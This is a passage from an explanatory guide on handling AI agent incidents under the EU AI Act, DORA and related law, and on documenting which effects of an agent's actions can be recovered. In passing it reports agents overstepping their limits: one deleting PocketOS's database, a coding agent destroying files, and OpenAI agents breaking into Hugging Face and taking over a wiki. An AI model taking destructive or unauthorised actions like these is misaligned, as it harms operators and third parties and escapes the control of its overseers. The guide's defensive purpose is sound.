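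Outcome (c) doesn't contain the word "serious", so a literal reading could cover a single wrongly handled application. The Commission reads it narrowly and would require a report only for infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. Under that reading, the software company in the previous section wouldn't have to report that its loan agent had deleted 20 files among 50,000 applications, but it would have to report an agent that rejected everybody from certain neighbourhoods, one of the Commission's own examples. The narrow reading spares authorities many minor reports, but the Act doesn't mention scale, and a court could disagree with the Commission.

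It is unclear whether a deleted database counts as harm to property under (d). The draft doesn't mention data in this context, and its tests are better suited to physical things: whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose, whether anybody can restore it, and whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price.

### When a backup decides whether a disruption counts

Under (b), a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. Suppose an agent that decides on welfare benefits for a national authority overwrites 50,000 payment records, and payments stop for a week. If the authority's payment system is critical infrastructure and the authority restores the records from a backup, the disruption was serious but reversible, so it falls outside (b). If there is no backup and nobody can reliably reconstruct the records, the disruption is irreversible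 under the draft.

A long repair doesn't by itself make a disruption irreversible. If the authority's staff could rebuild the payment records from bank statements in three months, the disruption would probably still be reversible. The draft's other examples of irreversible disruption include contaminated water, destroyed equipment with no readily available replacement, and a power substation that would take years to replace.

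This gives operators a reason to keep good backups, but it also hides near misses. The Commission describes incident reports as an early warning system, and without a report, another authority that uses the same agent but has no backup may not be warned. Article 20(2) partly fills the gap by requiring providers to tell the authorities when they learn that their system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no serious incident has occurred.

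The deadline for reporting a disruption under (b) is two days, and operators may also not know by then whether they can recover. More than 30 hours after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, its host still couldn't say whether the data was recoverable. The European Commission therefore wants an initial report whenever it is unclear whether the disruption is irreversible.

Another part of the draft could mean that (b) covers very little. Under Article 73(9), providers of Annex III systems have to report only fundamental rights infringements if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on them. The Commission concludes that this applies to providers of AI systems used in critical infrastructure, because operators already report disruptions under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and a related directive on critical entities. But the Commission also says in the draft that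 when a power company reports a disruption under NIS2, the provider of the AI system that caused it should treat the disruption as a serious incident if it is irreversible.

The second position fits the Act better because the exception depends on the provider's own reporting duties, and a software company doesn't take on a power company's duties by selling it an agent. Until the Commission resolves the contradiction, reporting would be the safer choice for a provider.

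### Deadlines and when the clock starts

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several countries, for instance when one company follows the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. According to the Commission, the two-day limit applies only if the breach is also a serious incident.

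The reporting deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after it happened. They are only the latest permissible dates. In general, the provider must report immediately once it has established that its AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause.

Article 73 also mentions when the deployer becomes aware, "where applicable", but doesn't explain when this applies. It could apply only to deployers that report in the provider's place. It could also mean that a bank's discovery of an incident starts the software company's reporting period, even if the bank takes days to tell the company. A cautious provider will count from the earlier date and require its customers by contract to tell it about incidents immediately.

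If the provider does not yet have all the facts, it may send an initial report and complete it later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, whereas NIS2 requires a final report within a month of the incident notification.

### A timeline for the loan agent

In this invented example, the software company launches its loan agent in January 2028 and updates it on 28 February. After the update, the agent rejects every applicant from six postal districts, emails them the decision and deletes their applications. At one bank this affects 300 people.

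| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | A bank employee notices the pattern | The bank suspends the agent and immediately informs the provider, then the authority |
| Tuesday 7 March | The provider reads the bank's message | The provider investigates the cause with the bank |
| Friday 10 March | Tests suggest that the update is to blame | The provider reports immediately, even without a full count of applicants |
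| Tuesday 14 March | Banks in two more countries find the same pattern | The provider reports a possible widespread infringement by 16 March |
| Friday 17 March | Seven days have passed since the first report | The authority must have taken appropriate measures |
| Tuesday 21 March | 15 days have passed since the bank's discovery | The general deadline expires, or a day later if the clock started with the provider |

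The provider can't wait the full 15 days, because by 10 March it has good reason to blame the update. Even if it had found no likely cause, it would have had to report by 21 March.

If a deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. Under the Commission's draft, this happens after 24 hours without an answer, so a bank could become responsible for the report and the investigation if it can't reach its software company over a weekend.

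Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. For a system that banks use for lending, this is generally the financial supervisor. If the software company had built the agent on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the Commission's AI Office instead, under a provision that the 2026 amendments added. The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's country, according to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act.

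### Suspending, investigating and correcting

Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend an AI system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must do so without waiting for the provider's agreement or a finished investigation. The bank in the example has to switch the agent off on Monday, even though nobody knows yet what caused the rejections.

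The provider has two overlapping sets of duties. If it has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to act immediately by bringing the system into compliance, withdrawing it from sale, disabling it or recalling it. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. After a serious incident report, Article 73(6) also requires the provider to investigate, which includes assessing the risk and taking corrective action. In the example, the software company would find out which part of the update caused the rejections, check whether people elsewhere are at risk, and fix or withdraw the update for all its customers.

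The investigation depends on the automatic logs that Article 12 requires. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months is short for mistakes that are discovered slowly. If an agent wrongly deletes 20 files at an even rate over a year and the provider keeps logs for only six months, a review at the end of the year can trace about 10 of the deletions.

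The phrase "under their control" matters for agents because agents act through other companies' systems. The bank's log may show that the agent asked an email service to send 300 rejections, but only the email service has a record of which ones arrived. The Act prescribes specific log entries only for certain biometric systems. A provider of an agent would still benefit from keeping a full log of actions and their inputs, since a log without the inputs may show that the agent deleted a file but not which one.

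### Preserving evidence while restoring the system

A provider that fixes a faulty agent may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Article 73(6) therefore prohibits "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first.

Read literally, this restricts investigations but not emergency measures. The software company would have to inform the authority before changing the agent's settings to see whether the rejections stopped, but it could disable the agent to protect further applicants without informing anyone first.

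The European Commission reads the rule more broadly. Its draft covers any change that could impair the authorities' assessment, such as software updates, configuration changes, modified log files and disabled monitoring tools. The draft makes no exception for urgent containment.

| Measure | Does the wording of Article 73(6) require notice first? | Does the Commission's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank stops using the agent | No, the rule binds the provider | No |
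| The provider revokes the agent's credential | No, if the purpose is containment | Possibly, as a configuration change |
| The provider rolls back the February update | Only if this is part of an investigation | Yes, if it could affect the later assessment |
| The provider clears the agent's memory | Only if this is part of an investigation | Yes, if the memory could help to explain the incident |
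| The bank restores the deleted applications | No, its database isn't the AI system | No, unless the bank has taken over the provider's duties and overwrites evidence |

The literal reading is better for emergencies. Article 20 requires the provider to disable a non-compliant system immediately where that is the appropriate remedy, so it would make little sense for Article 73 to prohibit the same step until someone had notified the authority. An automatic stop also takes effect within seconds, before anyone could send a notice.

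Even under the broad reading, the provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. A short message before it rolls back the update would be enough, and the Act doesn't require it to wait for an answer. The serious mistake would be to roll back without keeping a copy of the faulty version.

This is easier to avoid with software than with a damaged machine, because the provider can save an exact copy of the faulty version with its settings, instructions and logs. It can then return its customers to the January version and run its tests on the copy. OpenAI's responders did something similar in July 2026 when they took a compromised service offline but kept its storage for investigation.

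A copy may lack the agent's working memory if somebody ended the process instead of pausing it, and it can't reproduce the outside services the agent was using. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a test on the copy may not repeat the mistake. If an outside company hosts the model, the provider should ask that company to keep the same version available, because replacing the model would change the system under investigation.

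It can be hard to tell what counts as part of the AI system. Under Ding and colleagues' broad view of an agent's state, an employee who deletes a scheduled job alters the agent, while under a narrower view the employee changes only the operator's scheduler. Copying the job and its history before deleting it is sufficient under either view.

The Act's rule against altering the system applies to the provider but not to the deployer, in this case the bank, whose staff may be the first to touch the evidence. If they restore the whole database to its state on 28 February, they may erase the bank's own record of which applications the agent deleted. The software company should therefore state in its instructions for use what banks should copy before they repair anything.

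### An unfinished draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and companies could comment until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The law firm expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says the Commission later planned to develop the guidance during 2026. But Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

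The draft is incomplete. Its list of changes that count as altering an AI system ends with a bracketed ellipsis, and its sentence on when a provider should contact its notified body (the organisation that assesses certain systems before sale) breaks off after "if". The duty doesn't apply for another year, so the Commission has time to add an exception for urgent containment and to require a copy of the system before any change that isn't urgent.

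### Repairing the harm

By the end of March 2028, the software company may have done everything the AI Act requires by reporting the incident, finding the fault and correcting the agent. But the 300 applicants still have their rejection emails, and the bank doesn't have their applications.

For systems that the AI Office supervises, the amended Act allows periodic penalties to force a company to carry out corrective actions. The penalties can reach 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. But the corrective actions concern the AI system itself and don't extend to restoring a customer's file.

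Other EU laws deal with repair more directly. Article 12 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires these firms to decide which data they back up and how often, document how they would restore it, and test the procedures periodically. When a firm restores data with its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source. This separation is meant to reduce the kind of dependence that existed at PocketOS, whose host kept the ordinary backups in the same volume as the live database.

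DORA also requires firms to set objectives for how quickly they restore each function and how much recent data they can tolerate losing. A bank that backs up every four hours can lose up to four hours of changes. A fast agent can also delete data before any backup captures it. If an application arrives at 09:10 and the agent rejects and deletes it at 09:12, it appears in neither the 08:00 backup nor the 12:00 one. The bank could lose all 300 applications this way even if every backup worked. To prevent this, it would need soft deletion or a separate copy of each application as it arrives.

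After an incident, DORA requires a firm to run checks and reconciliations to make sure its restored data is correct, including data it reconstructs with information from outside parties. The shop had to do something similar with the payment company's list of refunds. The bank is responsible for this work, but its contract with a technology supplier must require the supplier to help when an incident involves the supplier's service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand.

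Restoring the files doesn't reverse the rejections. The bank could comply fully with DORA, which protects its systems and data, without reconsidering any applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a wider range of organisations and, where appropriate to the risk, requires them to be able to restore access to personal data in a timely manner after an incident. It also entitles people to compensation for damage caused by violations. The applicants might also have claims under anti-discrimination law.

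Under the new Product Liability Directive, a private individual can claim compensation from the manufacturer if a defective product destroys or corrupts their data. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an agent on a home computer deletes family photos and a specialist recovers them for €400, the owner could claim the €400. If the owner could restore the photos from a backup at no cost, there might be no material loss to compensate, according to the directive's recitals.

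The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. So the shop can't claim for its 1,200 customer records, and PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its database. The 300 loan applicants probably can't claim for their deleted applications either, because the bank held the applications for its business. The shop and PocketOS would have to seek compensation under their contracts or national law.

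A private claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when only the manufacturer understands the software. Under the directive, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it doesn't comply. The recitals also mention a presumption for products that lack logging required by law. A provider that neglects the logs the AI Act requires could therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

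### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55(1)(c) places a separate duty on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. They must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not anybody uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

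The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission has also published a reporting template, which makes clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies less reluctant to report early.

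OpenAI filed a report after agents had taken over a German wiki, but nobody has explained which obligation it was filed under. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so The Next Web sees no obvious deadline for such a case.

OpenAI also disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face to the AI Office. Lawyers could dispute whether it had to, because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an internal research model that it never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines whether or not the model was on the market.

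In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions focus on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. The newsletter's summary mentions no question about what the affected organisations lost or recovered.

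## How to document the recoverable scope before an incident

When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the founder needed more than a day to find out that the host had a usable copy. He could have asked about backups before the incident and written down the answer. An agent's recoverable scope is the recorded set of effects that its operator can reverse or offset, with the method, time limit and person responsible for each. The operator should write this record before the agent starts work, with a separate entry for each possible action.

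### Listing what the credentials permit

The list has to start from the agent's credentials, because a prompt or job description covers only what the agent is supposed to do. At PocketOS, Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also permitted deletions. Vanlightly recommends asking what kind of damage an agent's tools and permissions could do. At the shop, an employee would open the settings of every service the returns agent can reach and write down each permission. The result might look like this invented list.

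| Credential for | What the shop wants the agent to do | What else the credential permits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Refund returned orders | Refund any order, change the account that receives the shop's income |
| Mail service | Write to customers about their returns | Write to all 9,000 customers at once |
| Database | Read customer records | Change or delete records, delete whole tables |
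| Scheduler | Nothing | Create, change and delete jobs |
| Cloud storage | Save photos of returned goods | Schedule the deletion of encryption keys |

The shop should first remove the permissions the agent doesn't need, so that it doesn't have to plan recovery from actions those permissions would allow. It should then write an entry for every action the agent can still take, including those nobody expects.

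Settings pages can be unclear about what a permission includes, so it helps to try the forbidden actions on a test copy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. IMDA also points out that an agent with access to a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. The operator of such an agent has to list every account the browser is logged in to and what each account permits.

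The operator also needs to know which agents it has. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, recommends keeping a registry of agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. The shop's second agent would need its own entries because it works under its own credential.

An ordinary action can be destructive in the wrong circumstances. Vanlightly describes a user who asked the coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful, and its move commands then destroyed the files one by one. An entry for moving files should list both the usual effect and this worst case.

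### A complete entry for one action

Suppose the shop encrypts its backups with a key held at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company. If the agent scheduled that key for deletion, the backups would still exist, but after a waiting period nobody could read them. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Schedule the deletion of the backup key |
| Effect | Nobody can read the backups once AWS has deleted the key |
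| Who controls the system | The shop, through its AWS account |
| Method | Cancel the deletion and check that the key works |
| Recovery window | 7 days |
| Dependencies | The shop must cancel the deletion before it restores anything from these backups |
| Residual loss | Possibly new backups that failed while the key was unusable |
| Responsible person | Lea, with Tom as deputy |
| Last successful test | 16 November 2026 |

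AWS waits 30 days by default before carrying out the deletion, but whoever schedules it can choose any period from 7 to 30 days. An agent that schedules the deletion would therefore determine how long the shop had to notice. An operator should record the shortest window that the agent's permissions allow, which here is seven days.

A pending key deletion is also easy to overlook, because the data the key protects can remain usable until a service next tries to use the key. AWS lets customers set an alarm for attempts to use a key during the waiting period, but an alarm on the deletion request itself would give earlier warning.

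The dependencies field should also cover systems that copy or calculate from the changed data. HYCU, which sells backup software, gives an example in its post *AI Resilience Part 5*. An agent wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity, the planning system recalculates the quarterly forecast, and another program reassigns staff. Correcting only the opportunity could leave the forecast and the staffing wrong, so the entry would name both the planning system and the staffing program.

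Residual loss is whatever a successful repair does not restore. For example, companies that run GitHub, a platform for storing code, on their own servers can restore a deleted repository (a project's code and its history). According to the version of GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository* for these companies, the restored copy lacks release attachments and team permissions. If the shop's programmers needed those permissions to publish an urgent fix, they would have to set them up again first.

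### How long recovery windows last

Many providers publish how long customers have to reverse an action.

| What the agent changed or deleted | Recovery window | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Data in an Amazon RDS database | 1 to 35 days, depending on the settings | The customer |
| Files in Amazon S3 with continuous backup | Up to 35 days | The customer |
| AWS encryption key | 7 to 30 days, chosen at deletion | The customer |
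| AWS key for card payments | 3 to 180 days, chosen at deletion | The customer |
| GitHub repository | 90 days | The owner, or in some cases GitHub |
| Bitbucket Cloud repository | 7 days | Atlassian, which runs Bitbucket |
| Storage volume at Railway | 48 hours | The customer |
| Completed bank transfer | Depends on the bank and payment system | The bank, and usually the recipient |
| Delivered email | None | Only the recipient can delete it |

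The actual backup retention setting matters more than the maximum available. AWS's *Backing up and restoring your Amazon RDS DB instance* gives a range of 1 to 35 days for its managed databases and notes that longer retention can cost more. AWS's *Backup retention period* says that if the customer doesn't choose a period, the default is seven days for a database created on the website, but only one day for a database created through the programming interface or command line. Agents usually use the programming interface or command line, so a database that an agent set up may well keep backups for only one day.

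Similar actions can also have different recovery windows, so the operator can't copy a window from one entry to the next. After a deletion request, an AWS encryption key can be recovered for at least seven days, but the minimum is three days for keys used in card payments.

Some recovery windows depend on another party's help. According to GitHub's guide to its hosted service, *Restoring a deleted repository*, owners can restore most repositories themselves. If other people's copies of the repository remain linked to it, the owner has to ask GitHub's support, which accepts such requests only from paying customers. At Bitbucket, only Atlassian's support can restore a repository, according to *Restoring a deleted repository in GitHub and Bitbucket*, a post by GitProtect, which sells backups for both services. The entry should include the support address and the subscription required, so that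 the operator can check its plan before an incident.

Email "undo" and bank "recall" functions can reverse less than their names suggest. Email undo works by briefly delaying a message, and can't retrieve it once it has been sent. A bank recall is a request, which the other bank or the recipient may refuse. The operator should check its email settings for the length of the delay, and ask its bank or payment company how long it has to cancel a payment and who must agree to a recall after that.

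A recovery window may also not open immediately. GitHub warns companies running its software that a deleted repository can take up to an hour to become restorable. Someone who tries after 10 minutes and fails might wrongly conclude that the code is gone.

### The timing test

A window helps only if somebody can use it in time. For each action, the operator should check that

detection time + decision time + execution time < recovery window.

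Detection time runs from the agent's action until someone notices the mistake. Decision time covers finding out what happened and getting approval for the repair. Execution time is how long the repair takes, including any wait for another company's support.

Suppose the returns agent deletes customer records at 17:00 on a Friday and nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday. The table also shows the test for a refund and for a code repository that disappears while its owner is on holiday.

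| Mistake | Detection | Decision | Execution | Total | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records, backups kept 7 days | 64 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 67 hours | 168 hours | Passes |
| Deleted records, backups kept 1 day | 64 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 67 hours | 24 hours | Fails |
| Deleted Bitbucket repository | 14 days | 1 hour | 1 day | About 15 days | 7 days | Fails |
| Wrong refund, held for 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 13 minutes | 15 minutes | Passes |
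| Wrong refund, paid at once | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 13 minutes | None | Fails |

The operator should use times from drills or past incidents and include nights and weekends. Detection time is the hardest to estimate. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median mistake happened 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a three-hour task, that would put the mistake at about half an hour and the symptom two hours later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so a seven-day recovery window would already have closed.

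Decisions can also take a long time. Railway's current 48-hour window would have given Crane enough time, but if he had still needed 30 hours to learn whether recovery was possible, he would have had only 18 left. NIST recommends telling everyone involved in recovery, before an incident, which steps need authorisation and who must give it.

The test can reveal problems with actions that look safe. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, divides its internal IT requests into tiers. An agent handles 60% of these requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, because Dayos considers these actions fully reversible. A reviewer checks a sample biweekly. If that means every two weeks, a wrongly granted permission could last that long, or longer if the sample misses it. Dayos can withdraw the permission in a minute, but it can't undo the disclosure of any files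 the person has already read. Recording the window for each effect, instead of labeling the whole action "reversible", would show this.

If an action fails the test, the shop can keep backups for longer, set an earlier alarm or authorise someone to start the repair without asking. If it does none of these, it has to hold the action back or remove the permission.

### How much data to lose and how long to wait

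For data, the operator should also set the two objectives that DORA requires of financial firms. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data the operator can lose, measured in time, and the recovery time objective limits how long the system can be out of action.

Suppose the shop receives 12 orders an hour and backs up its database every night at 02:00. If an agent destroys the whole database at 14:40, the shop loses 12 hours and 40 minutes of data, or 152 orders. Rebuilding each order from emails and payment records might take 10 minutes, or more than 25 hours in total.

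AWS's *Backup and recovery for Amazon RDS* describes a daily backup combined with change logs that the service saves every five minutes, so the newest state a customer can restore is typically no more than about five minutes old. With this system, the shop would lose one order on average and could set a recovery point objective of five minutes. For files in S3, the gap is 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Continuous backups and point-in-time recovery (PITR)*.

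The recovery point objective matters most when the agent destroys the database itself. If the agent only deletes records, the database keeps running and the logs keep accumulating. The shop can then restore a separate copy of the database to one second before the deletion and transfer the missing 1,200 records. But if the agent deletes records over several minutes, no single restore time works for all of them. A copy from 14:40 lacks the new address that a customer entered at 14:43, before the agent deleted that customer's record at 14:46. The action log shows the time of each deletion, so the shop can identify these cases.

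Suppose the shop sets a recovery time objective of four hours, counted from the deletion. If it takes 10 minutes to notice, 20 to decide and two hours to restore, it meets the objective with 90 minutes to spare. After the Friday deletion, the shop would pass the timing test with seven-day backups but miss this objective by 63 hours. It would get its data back, but customers couldn't use their accounts all weekend. PocketOS would also have missed a four-hour objective, even though the restore took only half an hour.

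### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

If an agent's credentials can delete both a database and its backups, one misunderstanding can destroy both. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues that backups in the same account, under the same roles, are insufficient as a last resort. Snowflake sells write-once backups that nobody, including the account's administrator, can change or delete. Its argument also supports cheaper arrangements, such as a copy in a separate account whose password the agent and its developers don't have.

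An agent can make a backup useless without deleting it. AWS customers can change how long an existing database's backups are kept, so an agent with that permission could reduce the period from seven days to one. It could also schedule the deletion of the encryption key. The shop should use the agent's credentials in a test environment to try to delete a backup, shorten its retention period and schedule the deletion of its key. If any of these attempts succeeds, the shop shouldn't count the backup as part of the recoverable scope.

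This separation also fails if the agent can give itself new permissions, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre says operators should prohibit. The Centre also recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. The same protection makes sense for the recoverable-scope record. A copy outside the shop's systems, even on paper, would survive if an agent deleted the folder containing the original.

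### Testing the entries and keeping them current

The shop should treat a recovery method as unavailable until somebody has used it successfully. In *RDS*, a question on AWS's user forum, Peter describes a practice restore from automatic backups that produced a new database with only a very small part of the data. One forum post can't show how common such failures are, and a mistake in the procedure may have caused this one. Whatever the cause, it is much better to find the problem during an exercise than during an emergency.

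A useful test measures both the result and the time. If the live database held 48,000 customer records at the chosen moment, the restored one should too. The employee should also open some of the records and enter the measured time in the timing test. Compensating actions need small trials, such as refunding €1 to an employee's card and trying to cancel the refund, or sending a correction to staff addresses. The shop can't test whether customers will return money, so it should record the full €2,700 as a possible loss even if it expects most to cooperate.

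The responsible person should run the test, and the deputy should run the next one. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic operational skills as agents take over their work, and may then be unable to run critical processes by hand. A shop whose agent has handled every return for two years may have no employee who remembers how to match refunds with orders.

An entry goes out of date when the facts behind it change. IMDA recommends defining in advance what triggers a review, such as a new model, a changed tool, degraded performance or new legal requirements. For recovery, the shop should add changes to permissions, retention settings or provider terms, and the departure of a responsible person. Data growth can also make an entry outdated. If restoring 100 GB takes two hours and the time rises in proportion to size, restoring a 250 GB database will take five hours, which exceeds the four-hour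 objective even though no setting has changed.

IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes to prompts than for a new model, and that approach also suits this record. A new model with the same permissions can't do anything that isn't already on the list, but if it works three times as fast, it can issue three times as many refunds before anyone notices. A regular review, perhaps every three months, also catches changes that nobody reported. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk agent could include the record in its monitoring plan.

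### The completed record for the returns agent

The table shows what the record would have contained for the effects of the ten-minute incident. The entries are correct if the payment company pays refunds at once and the shop keeps backups for seven days. The agent starts at 14:40, creates the job and hands over the orders at 14:45, and an employee notices at 14:50. The second agent works at the same pace as the first.

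| Field | Refunds | Emails | Deleted records | Hourly job | Delegated orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | 60, worth €2,700 | 60 | 1,200 | 1 job | 1 list of orders |
| Who controls the effect | Customers and their banks | Customers | The shop | The shop | The shop, until a refund goes out |
| Method | Ask each customer for €45 | Send a correction | Copy missing records from a restored database | Pause, then delete the job | Cancel the second agent's work |
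| Window | None | None | 7 days | 15 minutes until the first run | 10 seconds until the first refund |
| Time to notice, decide and act | 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Dependencies | The correction must arrive first | Addresses in the restored records | A backup and its encryption key | The scheduler must be reachable | The second agent's log |
| Residual loss | Up to €2,700 | 60 customers received a wrong message | Some changes made just before the deletion | None if the job never ran | Up to €270 a minute |
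| Responsible person | Ines, accounts | Tom, customer service | Lea, IT | Lea, IT | Lea, IT |
| Last successful test | Customers' consent can't be tested | 9 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | Never |
| Result | **Not recoverable** without the customers | **Not recoverable**, only correctable | Recoverable | Recoverable before its first run | **Not recoverable** once refunds go out |

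The hourly job passes the timing test only because the agent created it at 14:45. A job created after 14:52 would have run at 15:00 before anyone could pause it. The shop could make new jobs wait at least an hour before they start, or remove the permission to create them.

A 15-minute hold on the payment tool would make the refunds recoverable, but the employee would have only two minutes to spare on the first one, and a short phone call could use that up. The €500 daily cap would still limit the loss if the employee missed the deadline. After either change, the shop should test the cancellation and update the entry.

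### The order of work in an incident

The record saves time because the people responding don't have to work out the methods and deadlines under pressure. At the shop, the response could proceed as follows:

1. Contain the incident. By 14:53 the employee has cancelled the run, paused the hourly job, cancelled the second agent's work and revoked the returns agent's credentials. Pausing the job preserves its history.
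2. Preserve the evidence. By 15:00 Lea has copied the action log, the scheduler's history and the current database to storage that no agent can change.
3. List the effects. By 15:10 Lea and Ines have compared the log with the database and the payment company's list, and looked for accounts or jobs that the agent created.
4. Repair the effects, starting with the shortest window. The records are the only effect left with an open window, and the corrections depend on the addresses in them. Lea finishes restoring them at 17:10.
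5. Notify the people affected. Tom sends 60 corrections, and Ines then writes to the customers whose money the shop wants back. If the law requires a report to an authority, its deadline may come earlier.
6. Verify the repair against sources that the agent didn't write.
7. Approve the restart. The manager lets the returns agent work again only after somebody has fixed the cause, and at first with fewer permissions.

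Sorting by window matters when one person has several repairs to make. Suppose Lea needs two hours to restore a database whose backup expires tomorrow, and 30 minutes to cancel a key deletion that takes effect in an hour. If she starts with the database, she loses the key, but if she cancels the deletion first, she can finish both in two and a half hours. When one person can start any of the repairs immediately and some order meets every deadline, doing the repairs in order of deadline will also meet them all. If no order does, the shop should prevent the most damaging losses.

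The steps can also overlap. If a repair needs another company's help, someone should contact that company during containment, because the period in which it can help has already started. The employee also shouldn't spend five minutes copying logs before stopping a second agent that is issuing refunds every ten seconds.

### How official guidance compares

Current guidance from the three public bodies supports most of this sequence, with different emphases.

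| Step | NIST | IMDA | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Prevent the incident from growing, automatically or by hand | Stop the agent's work and alert a supervisor | Restrict permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour |
| Preserve evidence | Protect the integrity and origin of incident data | Make records of failures impossible to delete | Give agents no write access to logs |
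| List effects | Establish the sequence of events and the systems involved | Trace each step and exchange between agents | Check agents' reports against system logs |
| Repair | Restore essential services in the right order, from backups that staff have checked | Prepare fallback solutions | Return to known-good agent behaviour |
| Notify | Inform affected parties as laws and contracts require | Give users a person to contact | Share useful information with trusted partners |
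| Verify | Check restored systems before using them again | Keep testing the agent in use | Confirm critical outputs with several sources |
| Restart | Fix the root cause first | Review significant changes before adopting them | Use evaluations to decide how much autonomy to allow |

NIST has the most detailed advice on recovery. It advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive, and its factors for setting priorities include recoverability, the importance of the affected systems and the impact on operations. It also advises weighing speed, precision and reliability when choosing a repair, such as restoring only the affected files. A hospital could reasonably restore its patient records before a test database whose recovery window is about to expire, because NIST doesn't base priority on the shortest window alone.

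According to NIST's guidance, responders to an intrusion sometimes have to choose between recovering quickly and watching the intruder to learn more. This trade-off matters less here because the shop gains nothing by letting its own agent continue. The action log and a paused copy of the process provide the same information without further refunds.

IMDA and the Australian centre concentrate more on limiting agents before they act. Both recommend assessing how reversible an agent's actions are, and the Australian centre also tells organisations to develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent. But its rollback advice is about returning the agent to known-good behaviour, which wouldn't bring back the 1,200 records.

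NIST also recommends an after-action report covering the incident, the response and the lessons from it. The shop can use the times it measured to correct its record. If Lea needed 20 minutes to find the second agent instead of the planned five, the next version should use 20. At €270 a minute, the extra 15 minutes raise the possible loss by €4,050.
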